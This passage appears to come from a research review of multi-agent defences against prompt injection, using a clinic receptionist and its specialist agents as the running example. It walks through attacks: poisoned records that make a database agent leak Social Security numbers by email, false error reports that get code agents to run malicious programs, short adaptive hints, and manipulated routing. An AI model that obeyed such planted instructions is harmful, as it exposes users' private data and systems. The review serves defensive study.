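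CaMeL, the DeepMind researchers' own system, tracks where each value came from. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and gives each variable tags, called capabilities, that record its source and who may read it. An address that came from an email is tagged as untrusted. The clinic, or whoever runs the system, can then set a policy that requires the user's approval before email goes to an untrusted address.

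This is more precise than a tool list, which either permits email or doesn't. But somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users who see too many approval requests may start accepting them all. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python features such as dynamic typing make it hard to prove in advance where data will flow. McKerchar found no mainstream agent product that had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern.

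Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a general principle. Once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger any harmful action. Their six design patterns include the dual-model pattern and a generalised form of CaMeL's approach. The other four are simpler:

- **Action selector:** the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results. A receptionist that only chooses a specialist works this way.
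- **Plan then execute:** the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. Hostile text can't add a call, but it can change the contents of one, such as the body of an email.
- **Map-reduce:** a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. A hostile document can affect only the answer about itself.
- **Context minimisation:** the system deletes the user's request from the context before the model writes its reply, so that instructions in the request can't shape the wording.

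### What typed returns cost

Variables protect the acting agent by hiding the untrusted text from it, so they don't help when the agent has to make a decision based on that text. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025), the quarantined agent can return information only as numbers, true-or-false values or choices from a fixed list. None of these can express a new instruction. The agent can return several values at once, but the designer caps the number so that an attacker can't use them to spell out a message.

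The experiments used three agents, each built in an ordinary and a protected version. The shopping agent looked for products in a simulated store, where a hostile review was written to steer it away from the right one. In the protected version, a quarantined agent turned each review into two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supported the product and how relevant it was. The calendar agent arranged meetings by email with someone trying to obtain the user's private appointments. Its quarantined agent returned only a list of suggested time slots. The bug-fixing agent worked from reports written to make it create an extra file. Its quarantined agent returned the type of bug and the files and line numbers to examine.

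| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, ordinary version | Tasks completed, protected version | Attack success rate, ordinary version | Attack success rate, protected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The protection didn't measurably reduce performance in the shopping and calendar tasks, because scores and time slots contain nearly everything the acting agent needs. The bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often with it, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the importance of natural language in bug reports. The clinic would probably see a similar difference, because typed returns would suit appointments and invoice amounts, but a doctor's letter doesn't fit into a list of choices.

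The zeros in the table follow from the design, and the experiment mainly checked that the software worked as intended. The zeros don't rule out false answers. A hostile reviewer can still make the quarantined agent give a bad product full marks, so the shopping agent uses the median score across all reviews. Jacob and colleagues count such manipulation as deception and exclude it from their definition of prompt injection.

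Their calendar agent also shows how an arrow can reappear later. The quarantined agent stores a description of the meeting as a variable, and the software copies it into the user's calendar without the acting agent reading it. But the acting agent can read the calendar, so hostile text in the description will reach it if it sees the entry while arranging another meeting, much like the note in the clinic's calendar. The experiment measured leaks only within a single email thread, so it would not have detected this. A designer could prevent it by permanently hiding descriptions from the acting agent.

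### A router that reads only trusted input

The designs so far protect an agent from what other agents return. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about a router that decides, for each task, which sources may supply the sensitive details of an action, such as the recipient of a payment. Although this router doesn't choose a specialist, the reasoning applies equally to a receptionist, because in both cases one model sets the limits for everything that follows.

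Before a task begins, the developers list every tool that can change something or send data out, along with its sensitive details and a default rule for each. When a user makes a request, the router reads the request, this list and some facts about the user's account. It may then adjust the rules, for example by accepting an address from Alice's emails if the user mentioned Alice. Software records where everything the agent reads came from, using evidence such as a verified sender address. Before a sensitive action runs, the software checks that each sensitive detail appears in a source that the rules accept.

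The proof compares two runs with the same request *r* but different hostile text *u* in the documents the agent reads. The router receives only *r* and other trusted input, so *u* can't change the rules it sets. The software that records origins ignores the content of text, so nothing written in *u* can cause it to be marked as trusted. If the agent proposes the same payment recipient in both runs, the software makes the same decision. Hostile text may change what the agent proposes, but rewording it can't get a forbidden value accepted. The proof assumes that the evidence of origin is truthful, that an attacker can't write to the user's trusted records, and that the developers' list is complete.

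Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks that often require an agent to change its plan as it learns more. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent and no defence, 49.6% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 46.7% of tasks when not under attack. With ROPE, 0.3% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 36.7% of tasks. The best competing defence with a low attack success rate completed 18.3%, and CaMeL completed none. CaMeL's developers reported that it effectively solved AgentDojo, so CaMeL's usefulness seems to depend heavily on whether the model can plan the task in advance. The four models in the test were much less capable than the best current models, so the completion rates are mainly useful for comparing defences.

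A router can still make mistakes even if hostile text can't steer it. The results above used Claude Opus 4.8 as the router. With Gemini 3 Flash, the attack success rate rose to 5.8%, because that model relaxed the default rules far more often. When Ma and colleagues let routers tighten the defaults but never relax them, no attacks succeeded with any of the four routers they tried. Under that restriction, the three cheaper routers completed only 15.0% to 18.3% of tasks. A clinic could apply the same precaution by using software to cap the access each kind of request can receive, whatever the receptionist decides.

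Across all the models and both benchmarks, 51 of the standard attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23 cases, the harm was in what the agent told the user, such as recommending a hotel that the attacker was promoting. In 21, the attacker put harmful content into a message to a legitimate recipient. In the other 7, the user had relied entirely on a source the attacker could write to for a sensitive detail. ROPE also blocked some legitimate tasks. It blocked payment of a user's electricity bill because the account number appeared only in the bill, and the software could not tell a real bill from a doctored one.

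### When the request comes from a stranger

ROPE's proof requires that the attacker can't alter the request, and the dual-model pattern assumes that the user is trustworthy. The clinic can't assume that its users are trustworthy, because anyone can write to it through its website. If the attacker writes the request, *r* contains the hostile text, and the router bases its rules on *r*.

Typed returns don't help here either. They remove the arrows leading back to the receptionist, but a stranger's message reaches the receptionist directly, and the design needs the arrows from there to the four specialists. The receptionist's exposure is therefore everything the clinic's specialists hold, even though it has no data or tools of its own.

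The remedy is to make each specialist's scope depend on who is asking. For example, software can take the patient number from the session data. Let Dᵢ(*s*) and Tᵢ(*s*) be the data and tools that agent *i* can use on behalf of sender *s*. If every agent's data and tools stay within what *s* is entitled to, so does their union, and a stranger who takes complete control of the receptionist can get only what an honest request could have obtained. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this for their booking assistant, which should have only the access to the calendar that the user has. For a shop's customer service agent, they suggest that software block access to other customers' data for the whole session.

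The clinic can also restrict what the brief may contain. In a medical example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues have a model convert a patient's description of symptoms into a fixed form with no free text, so that the patient's wording never reaches the model that writes the final answer. A receptionist could likewise send the appointments specialist only an action and a preferred week, each from a fixed list. The stranger could still choose among the permitted actions, but couldn't give the specialist new instructions. But Ana couldn't explain that she needs a late appointment because of her bus unless the form had a field for it.

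Limiting access by sender does not protect against text that somebody else left behind. If an agent reads the attacker's note while Ana is logged in, the note could make the agent use her access to cancel her appointment. The risk is greater when a staff member uses the same assistant, because staff are entitled to see many patients' files. Since the staff member's request is trustworthy, the clinic has to rely on typed returns, variables or checks on origin to keep the note from making the agent misuse those files.

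## Experiments that separate agents and then plant hostile instructions

Two experiments from 2026 measured how often attacks succeed against the simplest kind of separation, where one agent reads untrusted text and another holds the tools that can do damage. Both tested the restriction that the receptionist design depends on, which is that the agent reading the hostile text doesn't hold the tool the attacker wants. Neither included a receptionist choosing among specialists.

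### Splitting an email assistant in two

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, took an email assistant running on OpenClaw and divided its work between two agents. They then attacked it with emails from a public contest, which Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLMail-Inject*. The 839 contestants had tried to write an email that would make a simulated assistant send a message its user never asked for. There were four scenarios:

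1. The user asks for a summary of the two latest emails, one of which is the attacker's.
2. The user asks for a summary of the ten latest emails.
3. The user asks a question about a project, and search software gives the assistant the ten most relevant emails.
4. The user asks a similar question about a budget, and the attacker's message must also carry a profit forecast from another email.

The contest collected 461,640 submissions. Cheng and Tsao kept 41,173 that had succeeded in its first phase, then removed duplicates, leaving 22,899. "Succeeded" seems to mean only that the assistant called its email tool, because the contest's counts include about 41,200 submissions that led it to do so. Detectors had caught most of those submissions. Cheng and Tsao ran the 22,899 attacks against a single agent using the model GPT-5 mini, and 649 worked, an attack success rate of 2.83%.

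They then made two changes to the assistant. First, they split it into two agents. A reader agent opens the emails, and its only tool saves a summary. An actor agent reads the summary and can send email, but never sees the original messages. Second, they structured the summary as JSON, a text format with named fields, here for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items. A program also searched each summary for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and stock phrases from prompt injections, but it logged what it found without blocking anything.

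Cheng and Tsao tested each change alone and then both together against the 649 attacks that had worked on the single agent. When they tested structured messages alone, one agent still read the emails and had access to the email tool.

| Scenario | Attacks | Succeeded with structured messages alone | Succeeded with two agents alone | Succeeded with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of 2 emails | 149 | 6 (4.0%) | 1 (0.7%) | 0 |
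| Summary of 10 emails | 211 | 30 (14.2%) | 1 (0.5%) | 0 |
| Question about a project | 116 | 7 (6.0%) | 0 | 0 |
| Theft of the forecast | 173 | 49 (28.3%) | 0 | 0 |
| All | 649 | 92 (14.2%) | 2 (0.3%) | 0 |

Cheng and Tsao conclude that separation is the dominant mechanism and that it improved security 323-fold. They get this number by dividing the success rate of the 649 attacks against the single agent (100%) by their success rate against the two agents (0.31%).

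### How much of the 323-fold improvement is real

The single agent's 100% attack success rate is true by definition, since the 649 attacks were chosen because they had already worked on it. A model's output varies from run to run, so some of them would probably have failed on a second attempt. Cheng and Tsao do not report rerunning the attacks on the unchanged single agent, so part of the fall from 100% to 0.31% could be due to this variation.

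An attack's success can vary greatly between identical runs. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), the other main experiment, re-ran 11 attacks that had each succeeded once against its own two-agent design. Each attack was repeated five times, unchanged, and none of the 55 runs succeeded.

Some arithmetic gives limits for the OpenClaw result. Suppose Cheng and Tsao ran each attack once, and let *p* be an attack's chance of success on any one run, which may differ between attacks. If they had run the single agent on the 649 again, the expected success rate would have been:

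E[*p*²] / E[*p*]

The success rate on a second run can't be lower than E[*p*], which is about 2.83%. It is that low if every attack has the same small chance of working. The second run then produces about 18 successes, and a fall from 18 to 2 is a ninefold improvement. If the 649 attacks instead work every time, the fall is from 649 to 2, an improvement of about 325-fold. The published results don't show where the true figure lies between these two.

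The same table has a fairer comparison. With structured messages, the single agent let 92 of the 649 attacks through and the two agents let through none. Both numbers come from new runs on the same attacks, so neither was fixed by how Cheng and Tsao chose the attacks. This is good evidence that separation stopped nearly all of these particular attacks. Zero successes in 649 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%, so separation probably cut the success rate at least 30-fold. The difference between two successes without structured messages and none with them is too small to show that the messages added anything once the agents were separate.

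Cheng and Tsao also report an attack success rate of 0.009% for the two agents against all 22,899 attacks. They calculated this rate, rather than measuring it, by dividing 2 by 22,899, which assumes that every attack that failed against the single agent would also have failed against the pair.

Even the 2.83% depends heavily on the test. Cheng and Tsao credit it to better training in newer models, but the model alone doesn't explain the low figure. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed contest attacks on the same model, GPT-5 mini, in their own email assistant, 47% succeeded. The attacks they replayed may have been stronger, and their assistant was built differently.

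#### Attackers who had never seen the design

The contestants wrote their emails for a single assistant, so they had no reason to write attacks that would survive being summarised by one agent and read by another. Teams that eventually beat the contest's detectors needed an average of 89 submissions against the weakest type and 506 against the strongest, but no one had a chance to adapt an attack to the two-agent version. Cheng and Tsao list this among their limitations.

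An attacker who did adapt could try to exploit the reader's summaries. In the full version, injected content appeared in 63.7% of them. Some of this may have been harmless, since an accurate summary can mention an address that appeared in the email. But the reader's output can carry an attacker's text to the actor. In the terms of the clinic example, an arrow still runs from the reader to the actor, so the reader's exposure includes the email tool.

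Cheng and Tsao describe their defence as structural, meaning that it holds however the models behave. That is true of the reader, which has no tool for sending email, but not of the actor, which does. The actor received traces of the attacks and didn't act on them, but that result depended on how the model responded to their wording. For example, Cheng and Tsao write that isolation "categorically" blocks theft of the forecast, but the reader sees both the attacker's email and the one with the forecast, and could put the figure and a request to send it in the same summary.

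#### Useful work

The experiment did not measure whether the assistant still did its job. In all four scenarios the user wants a summary or an answer and never asks the assistant to send an email, so an assistant with no email tool would also have scored zero. A real user would want the actor to send some emails, including ones that depend on an incoming message. The actor would then have to tell a genuine request in the summary from a planted one.

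### Passing a short hint instead of a summary

Hu and colleagues measured both security and useful work. Their design, Twin Agent, also has a reader (the Explore Agent) and an actor (the Safe Agent), but less passes between them. The idea comes from residual coding, a compression method in which the sender transmits only what the receiver can't already work out. The reader can see everything the actor has done, so it can pass on the one fact the actor needs next instead of summarising a whole document.

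For fixing software bugs, the two agents repeat these steps:

1. Both agents see the code and the results of every command so far. Only the reader sees the bug report, which may come from a stranger.
2. The reader decides what it would do next. If the actor would need a fact from the report to do the same, the reader writes a hint of up to 100 characters.
3. Software cuts off or blocks any hint over the limit, and a detector blocks hints that look like prompt injections.
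4. The actor receives the hint with a warning not to treat it as an instruction, and runs one command.

This does not give the guarantee that typed returns give, because a short instruction fits in 100 characters. Hu and colleagues instead assume, from experience, that only long injections work on the strongest current models. An attacker would need a short injection that gets past the detector and still works on the actor.

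The experiments tested the design on three sets of tasks. The first was 232 real bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a standard coding benchmark. The bug reports contained planted instructions to delete a file or add a code to one. The second was AgentDojo, with the limit raised to 200 characters. The third was 60 customer management and finance tasks from the DecodingTrust-Agent benchmark.

| Tasks | Model | Design | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
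|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | GPT-5.2 | Undefended agent | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Coding | GPT-5.2 | Two agents that cannot communicate | 0% | 0% |
| Coding | GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended agent | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Customer management and finance | GPT-5.2 | Undefended agent | 95.0% | 10.0% |
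| Customer management and finance | GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| Customer management and finance | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undefended agent | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| Customer management and finance | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

The two agents that couldn't communicate fixed nothing, because the actor had no way of learning what the bug was. This extreme case doesn't fairly represent earlier designs, which at least pass variables between agents. The comparison with CaMeL, which plans a task before reading any outside data, is more informative. To save money, Hu and colleagues gave CaMeL's planning model 3 tries instead of the usual 10, which they say lowered its completion rate from about 35%. Even with 10 tries, CaMeL would have been far behind Twin Agent.

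Hu and colleagues suggest that a shorter, cleaner context might improve performance, but the evidence is thin, since the number of bugs fixed in the coding test rose only from 142 to 145. On AgentDojo's messaging tasks, completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7% (from 19 tasks to 14), though small gains in the other three groups made up for this in the overall score. Messaging tasks can involve reading web pages and writing to people about them, and 200 characters may be too few for that, but Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

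#### An attack designed for Twin Agent

Unlike Cheng and Tsao, Hu and colleagues also built an attack using knowledge of their own defence. They had a model write short hints meant to make the actor run a harmful command, then revise them over 100 rounds using the actor's response and the detector's verdict, which produced 20 hints. They then planted text in the bug reports telling the reader to copy one of these hints word for word.

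The reader copied the hint every time. As in the exposure calculation, the attacker fully controlled the reader, so the outcome depended on the channel and the actor. In single-step tests, the actor never ran the harmful command. Over full tasks, hints got past the detector in 57 of the 232 cases. The actor eventually did what the attacker wanted in 11 of those, or 4.7% of all 232.

These 11 attacks failed in all 55 re-runs. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that the successes were random, and they add that any success is still a security failure. The re-runs don't show that the risk is close to zero, because if each attempt had a 4.7% chance of succeeding, all 55 would still fail about 7% of the time. An attacker who can file hundreds of bug reports needs only one to work.

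The test also left out a stronger attack, in which a compromised reader gradually builds up a false story by sending a new hint at every step. The 100-character limit doesn't prevent this because it applies to each hint, not to the whole task. Hu and colleagues optimised each hint on its own because developing attacks over several steps would have taken too many resources.

### From two agents to several specialists

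In Twin Agent's coding test, an agent with no dangerous tools reads a stranger's bug report and sends a short brief to an agent that has such tools, much as a receptionist would handle a message from the clinic's website. But the Twin Agent reader has only one agent to send its hints to, so it can't misroute anything, and it stays involved at every step instead of handing the request over. In the OpenClaw test, the user is trustworthy and the attack arrives in the mail, which is closer to the appointments specialist reading a stranger's note.

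The bigger difference is how the designs divide the tools. Both experiments divide them by trust, so that no agent can both read hostile text and act on it. A receptionist design usually divides them by job, and one job often includes both reading and acting.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested a system of the second kind. They adapted AgentDojo so that an orchestrator receives the request and delegates to between two and four specialists, which for office work handle email, calendars and files. With no attack under way, dividing the tools did not measurably reduce task completion. Five models completed an average of 71.7% of tasks with the tools divided, against 71.0% with a single agent that had all of them.

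Separating the agents didn't stop the attacks either. Planted instructions succeeded 12.9% of the time on average, ranging from 0% with GPT-5.5 to 36.1% with GPT-4.1. Peters-Gill and colleagues grouped similar tools together, so the email specialist could read, send and delete email. An attacker who wants to send an email needs to compromise only that specialist. Their results cover three versions of the multi-agent system but no single agent, so they don't show whether dividing the tools made attacks rarer. Running CaMeL inside every agent reduced the success rate to 0.2%, and the rate fell to zero when messages between agents also kept instructions separate from data.

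The attacks were fixed in advance, which limits what the strongest models' results can show. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any added defence, so a better design could not have improved its result. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as general resistance, because attackers who adapt have beaten every frontier model in large public tests.

#### Tests with a router

Dividing work among specialists also gives an attacker a new target, the choice of specialist. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) found that 32% of attempts to manipulate an orchestrator's routing succeeded in a system of six agents.

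*Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) reports a small test of a router that chooses tools instead of agents. For each task, the router picked a few tools from a catalogue, and the agent could use only those. In the version that exposed about 2.4 tools per task, none of 108 attacks through tool results succeeded. In two other versions, 14.8% and 9.3% succeeded. The attacks in the first version failed mainly because the tool the attacker wanted usually wasn't available, which is the effect the receptionist design aims for.

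The same test showed how the protection can fail. When the catalogue contained one hostile tool with a description stating that it must be chosen, a router using an ordinary prompted model chose that tool in all 39 tasks. The router never chose the hostile tool when it had either of two milder descriptions. Two routers that scored each tool chose the one with the forceful description in 62% and 69% of tasks. A company that lets outside developers add agents to its list would face this attack, but a clinic that writes its own list of specialists wouldn't. *Beyond Plain MCP* concludes that a router's choice should never count as authorisation, which supports basing each specialist's access on the sender's verified identity.

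We found no experiment that combines a router, specialists with divided tools, and attackers who adapt to the design. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) includes a suitable environment for such a test, an airline customer service desk where a supervisor passes requests to specialists with separate privileges. But its main experiments leave out this environment, and its attacks do not adapt to the design.

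#### What adaptation does to other defences

Research on single agents gives some idea of what such an experiment might find. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against planted instructions that a model rewrote repeatedly, given only whether each attempt had worked. On GPT-4o-mini, a detector that had blocked every fixed attack, meaning one that was not rewritten, let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on that model, but only Progent did so against adapted attacks. Progent restricts which tool calls an agent may make, using rules based on the user's request.

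If the same pattern holds for separated agents, withholding the tool would still work as a defence, but the actor would become less resistant to hostile summaries. The OpenClaw result depends on both the missing tool and that resistance. Ma, Li and colleagues also found that attacks succeed far more often when the user lets the content the agent reads determine what it does. A brief to deal with an email as the specialist sees fit therefore gives an attacker more room than a brief to find a date in it.

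### What separation costs in useful work

Peters-Gill and colleagues' comparison suggests that narrowing each agent's tools barely reduces task performance. Restricting what the agents tell each other reduces it more, by an amount that depends on how the restriction works.

Summaries lose detail. Hagag and colleagues tested a design in which one model summarises tool results for the agent that acts. It resolved 9.2 percentage points fewer coding issues than the undefended system, with or without an attack. Twin Agent's hints avoided that loss on similar work. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differed, but it fits Hu and colleagues' argument that the acting agent needs one relevant fact at a time more than a full account.

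Planning ahead lowers task completion more. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL inside an orchestrator and four specialists on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, and completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Separating instructions from data between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so the losses may shrink as models improve. Most failures happened because an agent committed to a plan before seeing the data and then couldn't add a step that turned out to be necessary.

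Typed returns and hints are easiest to compare on bug fixing, where both tests used GPT-5.2. With typed returns, Jacob and colleagues' agent fixed about a third fewer bugs, but the reader could not pass on an instruction. With hints, Hu and colleagues' agent fixed as many bugs as it did without them, and 4.7% of adaptive attacks succeeded. The designer can adjust this balance by changing the length of the hint. When Hu and colleagues raised the limit from 50 to 200 characters, the agent fixed more bugs, but more attacks also succeeded. They measured bug fixing on only 20 examples. At 50 and 100 characters, running two agents cost about twice as much per bug as running one.

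The clinic could choose a different restriction for each specialist. Typed returns work well for appointments, so a hint there would add risk for no benefit. For a doctor's letter, a short hint would keep more of the meaning. But the agent that receives the hint should have only tools whose occasional misuse the clinic could tolerate, or should need a person's approval to use any others.

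## Experiments in which a hostile instruction crosses from one agent to the next

A compromised specialist is much more dangerous if its output can steer other agents, so the exposure formula counts every agent the specialist can reach. Several experiments have measured how often an attack spreads this way, mostly in systems with an orchestrator.

### One poisoned record and three agents

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) first makes the case for separating agents. In the paper's system, only the orchestrator knows about all the specialists. Each specialist works independently and doesn't know that the others exist, so a compromised one should lack the knowledge to do much harm elsewhere. The paper then presents an attack that gets around this separation.

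The system answers questions about a company's employees. One specialist agent turns questions into database queries, and another sends emails. The database has a public table of people's departments and a private table of their Social Security numbers. The database specialist can open the private table only when the person using the assistant is entitled to see it, so an attacker without that privilege can't get the numbers by asking for them, however they word the request.

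The attack goes through somebody who does have the privilege:

1. The attacker puts hostile instructions in the department field of a public record. A junior employee might be able to edit one, or a customer might send a complaint that the company's software files automatically.
2. A privileged user asks an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in.
3. The database specialist reads the poisoned record, follows the instructions and retrieves all the Social Security numbers.
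4. It returns them to the orchestrator with a request to email them to the attacker's address.
5. The orchestrator passes this on to the mail specialist, which sends the email.

Access control never failed, since the database released the numbers only during a privileged user's session. The database specialist was a confused deputy, using that user's authority for the attacker's purpose. The specialist had no information about the mail specialist, but this didn't prevent the attack because the orchestrator could identify which agent was able to send email.

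The specialists' scopes were wider than they needed to be. The database specialist could read text from strangers and private data in the same session, and the mail specialist could send email to any address. Using separate specialists for the two tables would only have added a step to the attack, because a compromised orchestrator could call both. Software that allowed email only to company addresses would have stopped this leak. Naik and colleagues tested neither change.

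### How often the attack worked

Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks, each with one version for an attacker who knows how the private table is organised and one for an attacker who doesn't. They combined these 20 versions with five ordinary questions and three database sizes, and ran each combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. An attack counted as successful only if the right data reached the attacker's address.

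The results give the expected number of user queries for each successful attack, which is the total number of runs divided by the number of successes, rounded up. The ranges below cover the three database sizes:

| Model in every agent | Queries per success, attacker knows the table | Queries per success, attacker doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
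| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 in the smallest database, no successes in the others | No successes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No successes | No successes |

(Two of these results appear with different values elsewhere in the paper, 13 instead of 9 for GPT-4.1 mini and 33 instead of 17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.)

The size of the database made no consistent difference. Hiding the table's structure made GPT-4.1 two to three times harder to attack but protected Gemini 2.5 Flash less. These figures average over all ten attacks, but a real attacker would try to use the best one. When the attacker didn't know the table's structure, one of the ten attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 about once every 10 to 17 queries, compared with an average of once every 34 to 56 queries for all ten.

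The attacks often disrupted the assistant's normal work, which might alert its users. With GPT-4.1 and the medium-sized database, the attacks reduced the share of ordinary questions the assistant answered correctly from 98% to about 64%.

### A weak specialist behind a strong orchestrator

Naik and colleagues tested a setup that a company might choose to save money, with its best model as the orchestrator and cheaper ones as the specialists. They used Claude Sonnet 4, their most resistant model, as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini, their most vulnerable, as both specialists. The attack succeeded once every 6 to 16 queries, almost as often as when GPT-4.1 mini ran the whole system.

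Judging from the logs, the stronger model didn't help because the database specialist had rephrased the attacker's instructions, which hid their purpose. The orchestrator never saw the original text, so it had little reason to suspect what looked like a routine request from another agent.

When the models were swapped, the attack succeeded in only two of the six settings, once every 84 queries in one and once every 250 in the other. So the agent that first reads the hostile text seems to matter more than the one in the middle. In a receptionist design, the first reader would be the specialist if the attack is in a stored record, but the receptionist if it is in the request.

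### What happened as the number of agents changed

Naik and colleagues also compared four versions of the system. The two smallest had no mail specialist, so the attacker's goal there was to get the private data copied into the public table. The largest added specialists for writing reports and managing calendars, neither of which the attack needed. The table shows queries per success when the attacker doesn't know how the private table is organised:

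| Model | Database agent alone (copying) | With an orchestrator (copying) | With a mail specialist (email) | With two more specialists (email) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12–42 | 8–13 | 7–13 | 6–12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23–39 | 24–62 | 14–20 | 33–46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 167–250 | 42–63 | 34–56 | 28–56 |
| o4-mini | 250 or no successes | 225–500 | No successes | No successes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No successes | 78–500 | No successes | No successes |

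Only columns with the same goal are comparable. Putting an orchestrator in front of the database agent made GPT-4.1 roughly three to five times easier to attack, but made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly harder to attack. The two extra specialists made Gemini 2.5 Flash at least twice as hard to attack and had little effect on GPT-4.1 mini. So adding agents had no consistent effect on security. But none of these versions narrowed the database agent's scope, so the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of dividing up data and tools.

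Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked data by email, but when the attacker knew the table's structure and wanted the data copied, the attack succeeded about once every 9 to 15 queries. Naik and colleagues suggest that the model had learned during training to recognise phishing, which usually involves a suspicious email address. A read-only database account would have prevented the copying with any of the models.

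### Leaks in a company of 100 people

Naik and colleagues warn that even a success rate of 1 in 500 could lead to a leak within five days in a company of 100 people, and that weaker models or larger companies could leak data within minutes.

The five-day figure assumes that each person asks one relevant question a day, which makes 500 questions in five days. If the runs are independent, the probability of at least one leak by then is:

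1 − (1 − 1/500)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Everyone would also need access to the private table, and every question would have to make the database specialist read the poisoned record. If only five of the 100 people had access and each asked one question a day, reaching 500 questions would take 100 days. But people who use an assistant for their work may ask far more than that.

The 1 in 500 rate is uncertain because o4-mini leaked the data only once in 500 runs with the smallest database, and never in its other 2,500 runs. GPT-4.1 mini is more worrying, since it would be expected to leak the data within about the first ten questions.

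### An earlier attack using false error reports

An experiment from 2025 found a similar weakness in systems that can run code. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. (CrewAI worked only with the two OpenAI models.)

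The user asks the system to open a web page. One agent reads the page and passes on a false error report the attacker wrote. To fix the supposed error, the system calls an agent that can run code, and that agent runs the attacker's program. The attack succeeded 45% to 64% of the time, depending on the framework and how it chose the next agent. Ordinary prompt injections succeeded in at most 1% of attempts.

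An individual agent's refusal gave little protection. GPT-4o never ran the malicious program when a user directly asked for it, but systems using GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of attempts when the attack came through a web page. In one AutoGen run, the agent assigned to write code refused, but the agent that read files wrote a malicious program instead, and a third agent ran it.

The attack also worked when AutoGen's agents took turns in a fixed order, with no model choosing which went next. Each agent could see part of what the others had said and done, so the false report still reached the agent that ran code. A receptionist that follows fixed rules has the same problem if its specialists share a conversation history.

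### Six agents and manipulated routing

Paul and Nandy tested a wider range of attacks on a system that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator directs five specialist agents, which retrieve documents, run calculations, analyse data, check regulatory compliance and write the output. They counted an attack as successful if it made an agent act outside its permitted role.

The tests covered 14 types of attack in four categories, with 50 examples of each. Direct attacks arrived in the user's request and succeeded 19% of the time. Attacks in documents and other tool results succeeded 43% of the time. Attacks passed in messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, and attacks on the orchestrator's coordination of the other agents succeeded 28% of the time.

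The last category includes manipulated routing, the attack most relevant to a receptionist. The attacker's text makes the orchestrator send a task to the wrong specialist. For example, compliance work can go to the agent that runs calculations, which has none of the compliance agent's safeguards. The attack worked in 32% of attempts. In a clinic, the equivalent would be sending a request for a patient's file to a specialist that didn't check who was asking.

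The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. Paul and Nandy report the highest success rate among the three for each type of attack, so each rate describes whichever model was most vulnerable to that attack. Current models would probably have lower rates. However, Paul and Nandy refined their examples against the agents' original instructions and didn't adapt them to the added defences, so attackers who did might succeed more often.

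#### The effect of each defence

Paul and Nandy tried four defences. The first gives every message a cryptographic signature and a record of the agents that contributed to it. The second checks messages at each agent's boundary for the wrong format, excessive length or text that looks like instructions. The third uses software to limit each agent's tools to its role, as in the receptionist design. The fourth monitors communication between agents for unexpected recipients and other unusual patterns.

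| Defence | Direct attacks | Attacks in tool results | Attacks between agents | Attacks on coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agents only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks at each boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Scoped tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring of communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

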